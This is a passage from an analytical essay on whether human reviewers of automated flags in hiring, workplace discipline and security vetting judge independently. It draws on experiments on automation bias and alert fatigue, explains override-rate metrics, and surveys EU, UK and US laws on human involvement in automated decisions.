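Expertise seems to protect reviewers somewhat. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The experts worked under time pressure on half the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases, experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer from the AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the experts' own first estimate did.

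Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident working alone, but more if they felt more confident while using it. A reviewer's confidence in a finished decision is therefore poor evidence that they reached it independently.

The 7 percent figure may overstate the harm, because the experts judged every image twice, weeks apart, and no comparison group worked without AI both times. People often give slightly different estimates on different days, so some of the experts' judgments might have changed anyway. But the figure fits older medical studies, in which 6 to 11 percent of judgments changed from right to wrong after bad advice.

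Military training may help as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm better matched how trustworthy it was.

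Cadets take courses on decision-making and on working with AI, so the comparison is encouraging for agencies that train their reviewers. But the army also selects cadets, and only 45 percent of those invited took part, so training may not explain the whole difference. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it does. An adjudicator is also likely to work with one system for years, and may come to trust it in a way that a 12-minute survey can't reproduce.

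These experiments don't suggest that people accept whatever a machine produces. The pathologists seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost accuracy by overruling a good AI when it was right. Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification. In screening, a reviewer who rejects a correct flag creates a miss.

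### When most alerts are false

People tend to trust a system more when it has been reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found participants made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Continuous vetting is unlikely to earn such trust if only a few alerts in every hundred lead to formal action. The greater risk there may be that analysts get used to dismissing alerts.

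Computer-security analysts also have to judge which automated alerts are real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on how they do this. In one large organisation, only about 1 alert in 10,000 led back to a real attack. Analysts who face so many false alerts start to suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on the tool's severity score. Tired analysts may therefore ignore a serious alert marked "low" and escalate a harmless one marked "high".

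Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by measurable signs, including the share of alerts that receive no decision and the fall in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and a later point. If an analyst judges 90 percent of alerts correctly at nine in the morning and 78 percent at four in the afternoon, the decline is 12 percentage points. But the evidence Ndichu and colleagues cite for such a decline comes mainly from analysts' own reports, and few of the AI remedies in their review have been tested in a working security team.

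DCSA's analysts have some protection that security teams lack. Their thresholds remove many trivial records before anyone sees an alert, and each alert names a person and usually a document that they can check. But alerts more than tripled in about two years, and the agency has published nothing on its analysts' accuracy over a day or a week.

Fatigue and excessive trust probably occur at different stages. Analysts see every alert, including those for wrong names and small debts, so they are more prone to fatigue. By the time a case reaches an adjudicator, an investigator has confirmed the facts, so the adjudicator has better reason to trust the file and may trust it too much. Where software approves clean cases, the danger is an error of omission, in which people overlook a problem because no alert appeared. More human review alone would not address all three problems.

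### Blame, loyalty and discretion

We can learn little about defensive upholding from experiments with volunteers, because a volunteer who clears the wrong person faces no inquiry. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding from psychology that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Others can criticise an official for dismissing an alert about someone who later becomes a spy, but an official who leaves Joan's alert open while she loses a new post has only waited. If this finding holds in vetting, we would expect long delays more often than unjust revocations. The contractors' complaints fit that pattern, though a shortage of investigators could also explain it.

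Loyalty can push reviewers the other way. Police early-warning systems alert a supervisor when, for instance, an officer has drawn an unusual number of complaints. That supervisor may like the officer, depend on them during a shift, and share responsibility for what they did. A police force could test whether this affects decisions by sending the same alerts, with names removed, to supervisors elsewhere and comparing the results. If the officers' own supervisors dismissed many more alerts, they might be protecting their staff or know something the file omits, so the force would need to check their reasons. Military commanders are in a similar position, which may help explain why most of the arrests sent to them in Dickerhoof and colleagues' study had no matching incident report.

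Field evidence from hiring suggests that discretion can make decisions worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes a 2018 study of 15 service firms that used a job test. Managers who appeared to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. This is a correlation, and some of those managers may have had fewer good applicants to choose from. The review also warns against concluding that less human discretion is always better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a manager who often overrules software is adding useful knowledge.

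### Remedies

Agencies and employers could try several measures to make reviewers more independent. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers to ask about their systems, including whether more than one person oversees each case, whether the screen reveals the AI's output in stages, and whether the system logs overrides. The questions are sensible, but the list includes no evidence that any of these measures works.

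**Judging before seeing the score.** The software could show the analyst the two sets of personal details in Joan's alert, ask whether they belong to the same woman, and reveal its 92 percent score only after the analyst had answered. The analyst would still know there was an alert, but this should keep the score from anchoring the first judgment, and it would record what the analyst thought before seeing it. Edakoth and colleagues also mention research in which combining separate human and machine judgments of faces improved the overall result.

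The evidence that judging a case before seeing the software's advice improves final decisions is indirect. In the experiments with pathologists and cadets, participants judged first and saw the advice later, and the pathologists seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so we don't know how much the order helped. People who have committed to an answer might also stick to it when the software is right. An agency could test this at little expense by randomly assigning analysts to one order or the other for a few months.

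**Planted test cases.** A manager can slip alerts with known answers into an analyst's queue and see which ones the analyst gets wrong. This is the most direct way to measure review quality, though it is less certain to improve it. The unqualified candidate in the Washington experiment tested attention, but the AI never recommended that candidate, so a participant could pass without disagreeing with the AI. A test of independence needs cases in which the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Edakoth and colleagues built their test from actual mistakes by commercial programs, and a vetting agency could do the same with old false matches that investigators had settled. The agency would also need to plant true alerts, or an analyst could pass by dismissing everything.

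Requiring reviewers to give reasons lets a supervisor check their decisions. But if only one decision, upholding or overruling a flag, needs a reason, reviewers may favour the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Baweja and colleagues recommend that staff write down their reasons for overruling a flag. On this evidence, that rule alone could lead busy analysts to overrule fewer flags. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove the difference in effort. The reason should cite a particular document or detail, since a reviewer can write "reviewed and confirmed" without thinking.

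A reviewer can check a flag more easily when the software's explanation points to a court record. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a fluent explanation without evidence can make a weak flag look authoritative. The review suggests comparing people who work unaided, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence.

A second opinion helps most when the second person doesn't know what the first decided. Suppose a match in the face experiment counted only if two volunteers both accepted it at the strictest level. If their errors were independent, they would jointly accept about 4 percent of the false matches (0.21 × 0.21) instead of 21 percent, and about 45 percent of the true ones (0.67 × 0.67) instead of 67 percent. Requiring agreement would therefore greatly reduce false alarms but cause many more misses. In practice, it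 would reduce false alarms by less than this, because two faces that look alike to one person usually look alike to another. It would be better to send disagreements to a third, more expert reader.

There is already some evidence from vetting that second readers can catch errors even when they know the first decision. The lawyers who check statements of reasons before contractors receive them rejected about 9 percent as inaccurate. These were real cases, in which a mistake could have ended someone's career. Giving every alert to two analysts would double the work, so an agency would do better to keep second readers for decisions that could hurt someone badly and for a random sample of the rest.

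The evidence on whether giving reviewers more time helps is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists under time pressure did not accept wrong AI advice more often, but when they did accept it, their answers were further from the truth and the AI's estimate influenced them more. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people under time pressure relied on automation more, and another in which they relied on it less. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters who took 30 seconds instead of 19 were hardly more accurate.

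The laboratory participants could not use extra time to obtain new evidence. An analyst who has two hours instead of 36 minutes can order court papers, so workload limits may matter more in vetting than they did in the laboratory. But limiting workloads without adding staff would lengthen the queue.

Some evidence suggests that training helps, depending on what people learn. Participants in the Washington experiment who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. The overall effect was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was. In comparisons with Asian candidates, the change came from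 participants choosing fewer of them for low-status jobs, which few employers would consider an improvement. Neither hiring experience nor having heard about AI in hiring made a measurable difference.

Practice with feedback may be more useful than general warnings about AI. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study learned whether each of their first 12 decisions was right, and those with the weaker AI got better at working with it. Vetting staff rarely get such feedback. An analyst who wrongly drops an alert may never find out, so practice would have to use settled cases.

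### Why an override rate is not enough

To show that its reviewers are independent, an agency might publish how often they dismiss the software's flags. This figure can't show whether the dismissed flags were wrong. In the invented example below, three reviewers each receive 1,000 flags, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong.

| | Selective reviewer | Arbitrary reviewer | Cautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
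| Wrong flags dismissed | 880 | 810 | 598 |
| Right flags dismissed | 20 | 90 | 2 |
| **Override rate** | **90%** | **90%** | **60%** |
| Share of wrong flags caught | 98% | 90% | 66% |
| Share of right flags kept | 80% | 10% | 98% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.9 | 0 | 2.5 |

The selective and arbitrary reviewers have the same override rate, but the arbitrary reviewer does no better than chance. The arbitrary reviewer also catches 90 percent of the wrong flags, which would look impressive if reported alone. The problem is visible only in the share of right flags kept. An agency therefore has to measure both shares, which sensitivity combines into one number.

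The cautious reviewer is nearly as good as the selective one at telling correct flags from false ones, but requires much stronger evidence before dismissing a flag. As a result, the cautious reviewer leaves 302 innocent people under suspicion, compared with 20 for the selective reviewer, and misses 2 real problems instead of 20. More training in reading court records would not change that balance much. The agency has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss, and tell its reviewers what it decided.

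In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters whose AI was 75 percent accurate departed from its advice 47 percent of the time, and those whose AI was 85 percent accurate did so 26 percent of the time. The two groups were almost equally accurate, so anyone who judged them by how often they overruled the AI would have wrongly concluded that one was much better than the other.

To calculate the two shares, an agency has to know which flags were right. It knows this immediately for planted cases, but it needs many of them to judge one reviewer. If an analyst catches 40 of 50 planted false flags in a year, their true rate could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths, so the results are more reliable for assessing a team than for ranking its members. Blind second decisions on real cases show how consistent reviewers are, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The later behavior of the people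 screened is better evidence, but it takes years to emerge, and some misconduct is never discovered.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to the software more for some people than for others, and the same records could be used to do this. A reviewer might catch 90 percent of false flags about engineers named Miller and 70 percent of those about engineers named Chen. The reviewer's average would look respectable, and no single file would show the difference.

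## What the law requires of the reviewer

Dana Holt, a hypothetical reviewer, upholds 200 flags in an eight-hour day. She has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, but she presses "confirm" every time without opening the file. Whether this is illegal, and whether the people she decides against can do anything about it, depends on where she works and how her decisions affect them.

| Rules | Status | What the human must do | What the flagged person gets |
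|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, Article 22 | Applies since 2018 | Take a real part, or the decision counts as automated | For many automated decisions: human review and a way to contest the result |
| EU AI Act, employment systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Oversee the system with competence, training and authority | Notice, and an explanation of the AI's role |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 2026 | Have "meaningful" involvement, or the decision counts as automated | For automated decisions: information, a reply, human review and a way to contest |
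| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | In force | Nothing | A copy of the report before rejection, and a right to dispute errors |
| California's SB 947 | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Corroborate the software's output | Notice after the decision, and a description of the data on request |
| US security clearances | In force | Decide on verified information | Written reasons, a reply and an appeal within the government |
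| US suitability for federal jobs | New rule since 30 July 2026, new appeals since 2 September | Prove the charge if the person appeals | Notice, 30 days to answer and an appeal within the government |

### European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An employer can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it and includes safeguards for the person. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

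The word "solely" gives employers a reason to add someone like Holt. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018, where they explained that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. Holt may have the authority, but she considers no data, so her decisions still count as solely automated. Her employer therefore needs one of the exceptions, and a job applicant she turned down could ask for a proper review.

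The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the bank was unable to.

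The same reasoning probably applies to a company that sells scores to employers. If Holt confirms every score the company sends, the employer draws on them about as strongly as possible, and the company may have made the decisions. But the court did not define "strongly". An employer whose reviewers depart from the score in one case in ten could argue that the reviewers decide for themselves, and a court would have to look at how they do so.

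The EU's AI Act classes software for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff as high-risk. The maker must design it so that the person overseeing it can interpret and override its output and stay aware of automation bias. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone adversely affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions that a human made with the software's help.

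These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not specify how many minutes a reviewer must spend on each file. An employer that gave Holt a training course and an override button would have met part of its duty, but a workload of 200 flags a day would be good evidence that it had not given her enough support.

### United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Under older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation, consider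 the available data and be able to go against that recommendation, a test Holt would also fail.

Failing the test matters less in Britain than in the EU. A British employer no longer needs a special exception to automate a decision unless it uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The employer must tell the person about the decision and let them reply, contest it, and get a human to intervene. Holt's employer could therefore dismiss her, openly let the software decide, and still comply with the law as long as it handled objections properly. Applicants might be better off, because the employer would have to tell them that no human had judged their case.

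### Background checks and hiring software in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the reports that background-check companies sell to American employers. It requires the companies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, but it doesn't require human review. Before an employer rejects someone because of a report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The person can dispute an error, and the company normally has 30 days to investigate.

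If Holt rejects 200 applicants a day on such reports, her employer complies with the Act as long as it sends the required documents on time. If the reporting company confused an applicant with a criminal, the applicant can get the record corrected, but the Act doesn't oblige the employer to hold the job open for 30 days. The Act also doesn't cover most of what an employer records itself, such as which files staff download.

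In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court limited who can claim damages for a false match. TransUnion, a credit agency, had compared first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers without checking birth dates. It labelled 8,185 people in the case as potential matches. The court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for inaccurate reports, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to anyone. A false flag that stays in a company's files may therefore give the person no claim in federal court, even if the company was careless.

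Anti-discrimination law also applies to hiring software, whether or not a human confirms its output. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells such software, after employers that used it turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He says the software disadvantages applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as an agent of those employers, and in May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If it does, Holt's confirmations would be no defence, and they would help Mobley's side by showing that the employer had adopted the software's choices unchanged.

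California's own anti-discrimination rules for automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026).

### California's law on automated firing

California enacted State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, 2026). It deals directly with reviewers like Holt. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the act applies whenever an employer relies "primarily" on software to fire or discipline an employee. A human must then corroborate the output. If they can't, or if they find it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, and say whom to contact.

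Holt doesn't corroborate anything, so her employer could not lawfully fire anyone based on her confirmations, and its notices would contain a false statement. But the employer might argue that it relied primarily on a manager's opinion and that the software was only one factor. The fired employee would have little evidence about this, because the employer has to send the notice only if it relied primarily on the software.

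Lawmakers also weakened the check itself. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and gather supporting information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The final law lets the reviewer use the information that the software used to produce its output. Suppose a faulty door reader logs a warehouse worker's badge, and software flags him for leaving his post. A reviewer who checks the door log will find the same entry and may honestly believe that it corroborates the flag. A phone call to the worker's supervisor would have shown that he was at his post, but the law doesn't seem to require that call.

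Enforcement is modest. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each of Holt's confirmations led to an unlawful dismissal and counted as one violation, a day's work would cost her employer $100,000. For a single dismissal, $500 may be less than the cost of a proper investigation, although a court can also order other relief. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages and get a copy of the last 12 months of their data. Amendments removed the right to sue and replaced the copy with a description.

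The law also excludes hiring, so it would not affect Holt if she rejected 200 applicants a day. In 2025, the governor vetoed a broader bill that covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors and usually required notice before an employer used the software. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) acknowledges that automated systems can work much faster and on a much larger scale than people, which may be one reason lawmakers limited the human check to the decisions that hurt employees most.

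From January 2027, a second California law, AB 1883, will prohibit employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer a worker's emotional state. It has a safety exception, and its scope is still uncertain.

### Security clearances

The rights of people who face losing a clearance go back to *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, had lost his clearance and then his job because of statements by people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded with an order that gives contractors a written statement of reasons and a chance to reply, usually with a hearing. A 1995 order gives government employees written reasons, access to documents, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel. Under both orders, the government can withhold information to protect national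 security.

These rights begin only when the government proposes to deny or revoke eligibility, so the law gives more protection against a careless adjudicator than against a careless analyst. If Holt were an adjudicator who proposed 200 revocations a day, each person would receive reasons and could reply, and somebody else would have to read the file. If she were an analyst who forwarded 200 alerts a day unread, none of these rights would apply, and people could lose new posts, as Joan Pruett did, with no decision to appeal.

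Courts add few requirements for the reviewer. Thomas Egan worked at a US Navy submarine base and lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance over criminal convictions and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal employees' cases. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the reasons for the denial. A clearance decision is a prediction of what someone may do with secrets, and the Court thought outsiders were not equipped to second-guess it. The board could check only matters such as whether the Navy had denied the clearance and followed the procedure for removing him.

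In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court extended this limit to people in sensitive posts who don't need access to secrets, including an accounting technician. The same court had accepted in 2008 that the board can examine whether an agency followed its own clearance procedures. An employee might therefore win by showing that the agency gave no reasons. It would be much harder to win by showing that the adjudicator gave reasons but never thought about them, because the board would then come close to judging whether the decision was right.

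### The suitability rule of June 2026

Suitability, which is separate from access to secrets, concerns whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for a government job. Until 30 July 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could use suitability rules against established employees only for lying or fraud when they were hired. It can now also remove them for later conduct. The grounds include crime, dishonesty, violence, illegal drug use and failure to meet financial obligations, according to *Suitability and Fitness* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations. OPM can also bar a person from most federal jobs for up to three years, and can impose another bar if they apply again.

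According to FedManager's *New OPM Rule Makes It Easier to Remove Federal Employees*, OPM said the rule would make the process more efficient and consistent. FedManager describes the rule as a new power for agencies, but agencies can only refer established employees to OPM, which makes the decision. The Performance Accountability Council presents the rule as part of the same reform as continuous vetting, whose alerts are an obvious source of cases.

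Suppose Holt works in the security office of an agency where an alert links Peter Lang, an invented benefits clerk, to a stranger's arrest for fraud. OPM's *Implementation Guide* (July 2026) bars agencies from referring an "unvalidated continuous vetting alert". They must first resolve the issue by investigating it or contacting the person, connect the evidence to one of the legal grounds, and include any explanation the person has offered. If Holt forwarded the alert without reading it, OPM should send it back.

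If OPM accepted the case anyway, it would have to give Lang written notice at least 30 days before removing him. He could see the evidence, answer in writing within 30 days of the notice, and stay on the payroll in the meantime. The official who proposed the removal could not also decide it, and the two officials could not discuss the merits privately. These rules keep the second official independent of the first, but both may still start from the same mistaken record that the software used.

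Lang could appeal a decision against him by disputing either the charge or the procedure. If he denied the charge, the government would have to prove that it was more likely true than not, and it should fail if its evidence is another man's arrest record. A procedural appeal could rest on only four faults: no proper notice, no notice of his right to a representative, less than 30 days to answer, or no written decision with reasons. Holt's failure to open the file is not one of them. The rule also requires agencies to use accurate records and consider all available information, but Lang could not win a procedural appeal just by showing that they had not done so.

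Her failure would probably still come to light. The government must file a complete record of the case, including its analysis of each charge and of any evidence in the person's favour. If nobody had done that analysis, Lang and the person deciding his appeal could see that it was missing.

The person who decides a suitability appeal now works for OPM. Previously, a judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board heard the case, the three-member board reviewed it, and either side could go on to a federal appeals court (Government Executive, 2026). Under an OPM rule (2026), new suitability appeals have gone to OPM since 2 September, and courts cannot review its decisions. According to OPM's August *Implementation Guide* (2026) on appeals, its adjudicators normally decide on the written record but must hold a hearing if the result depends on whether a witness is believable.

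OPM says people who took part in a case will have no part in the appeal. But the office of the Suitability Executive Agent handles referrals from agencies as well as appeals, so when OPM ordered the removal, its staff must decide whether to overrule their colleagues. OPM's best argument for the change is speed. It aims to decide suitability appeals within 60 days, and points out that the board resolved only 55.8 percent of its cases within 120 days in fiscal year 2025. OPM's 60 days is still a target, so it will take some months of decisions to show whether OPM is faster. It has promised to publish its decisions or summaries of them, which should also show how often it overrules itself.

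AFGE, the largest union of federal employees, and its allies sued on 24 August. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Congress gave employees a fixed procedure for misconduct cases in 1978 and that OPM cannot replace it with a suitability decision. It cites an OPM estimate that half of all removals will move to the new route. Wagner (2026), in *Unions*, reports that the unions see the change as a way around the 1978 law. The suit challenges the June rule on removals, not the August rule on appeals, and the June rule was still in the federal code on 9 November 2026.

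The older procedure still exists, and an agency can use either procedure or both at once. Lang can appeal to the board and then to a court if his agency fires him under the 1978 law, but not if it refers the same arrest to OPM. The agency's choice therefore determines whether an independent judge can examine the alert.

### Exemptions for national security

Most of these rules are limited or do not apply in national security work, where governments screen people most closely. EU data protection law does not cover national security, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In Britain, an organisation can disregard many data protection rights when national security or defence requires it. The head of a US agency can delay the notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act if giving it would endanger a national security investigation.

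California's exemption is narrower. The law does not prohibit defence and aerospace firms from using automated systems they reasonably need to comply with federal law or a federal contract. An earlier version exempted such uses entirely. An engineer like Joan may therefore keep some protection against her employer's software, depending on what the contract requires.

Agencies have good reasons to limit notice, since telling a suspected spy about a flag could lead them to destroy evidence, and a full explanation could expose an informant. But these reasons don't apply to the duty to open the file, because a reviewer can check a record in secret, and an agency can have a second reviewer check the first without telling the employee. A government could therefore exempt itself from giving notice and still bind itself to a proper review.

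### Whether a required human protects anyone

One objection to these laws is that they only appear to offer protection. A legislature can require a human reviewer but can't easily make her think about the decision, and the experiments on résumé screening suggest that even people who read the file often follow biased advice. Holt's signature makes it look as if a person carefully considered the machine's decision. If the decision turns out to be wrong, her employer can blame her, even though it gave her only 2.4 minutes to review it.

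European and British law can make this worse. The rights to human review and to contest the result apply only if no human took a meaningful part in the decision. Suppose Holt's employer tells her to spend her 2.4 minutes reading each file, and she still confirms every flag. A court might find her involvement meaningful. An applicant she wrongly rejected would then have fewer rights than one rejected by the software alone, though they might have received little more attention. Employers therefore have a reason to pay for just enough human review to prevent these rights from applying.

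The reply is that requiring a human reviewer makes someone responsible for the decision. A person who must sign a decision can be asked to explain it, and an employer who must name a reviewer can't blame the computer. Reasons also make an appeal possible, because a score is hard to contest. Lang can answer a charge of fraud by proving that he is not the man the police arrested, but he could do very little about a risk rating of 87. On this view, Holt's review can be useful even if it isn't good, as long as it leaves a record and a better reviewer can correct it.

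The reply is convincing for people who learn of a decision and contest it, but many won't. If only about 4 percent of flags were right, as in the earlier illustrative example, some 191 of Holt's 200 daily confirmations would be wrong. If one in ten of those people appealed and all of them won, 172 wrong decisions a day would stand. Appeals also don't correct misses.

Responsibility and appeal also depend less on the human reviewer than the reply suggests. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a copy of the evidence and a way to correct it without requiring any reviewer. The government's duty to prove its charge would help Lang most, and it would apply even if software had made the first decision. A human reviewer adds something these duties can't when she finds the error before anyone loses a job. She has to open the file to do that, and California's law comes closest to requiring it.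 But none of the laws described here sets a minimum time for each file or requires an employer to test its reviewers with flags it knows are wrong.
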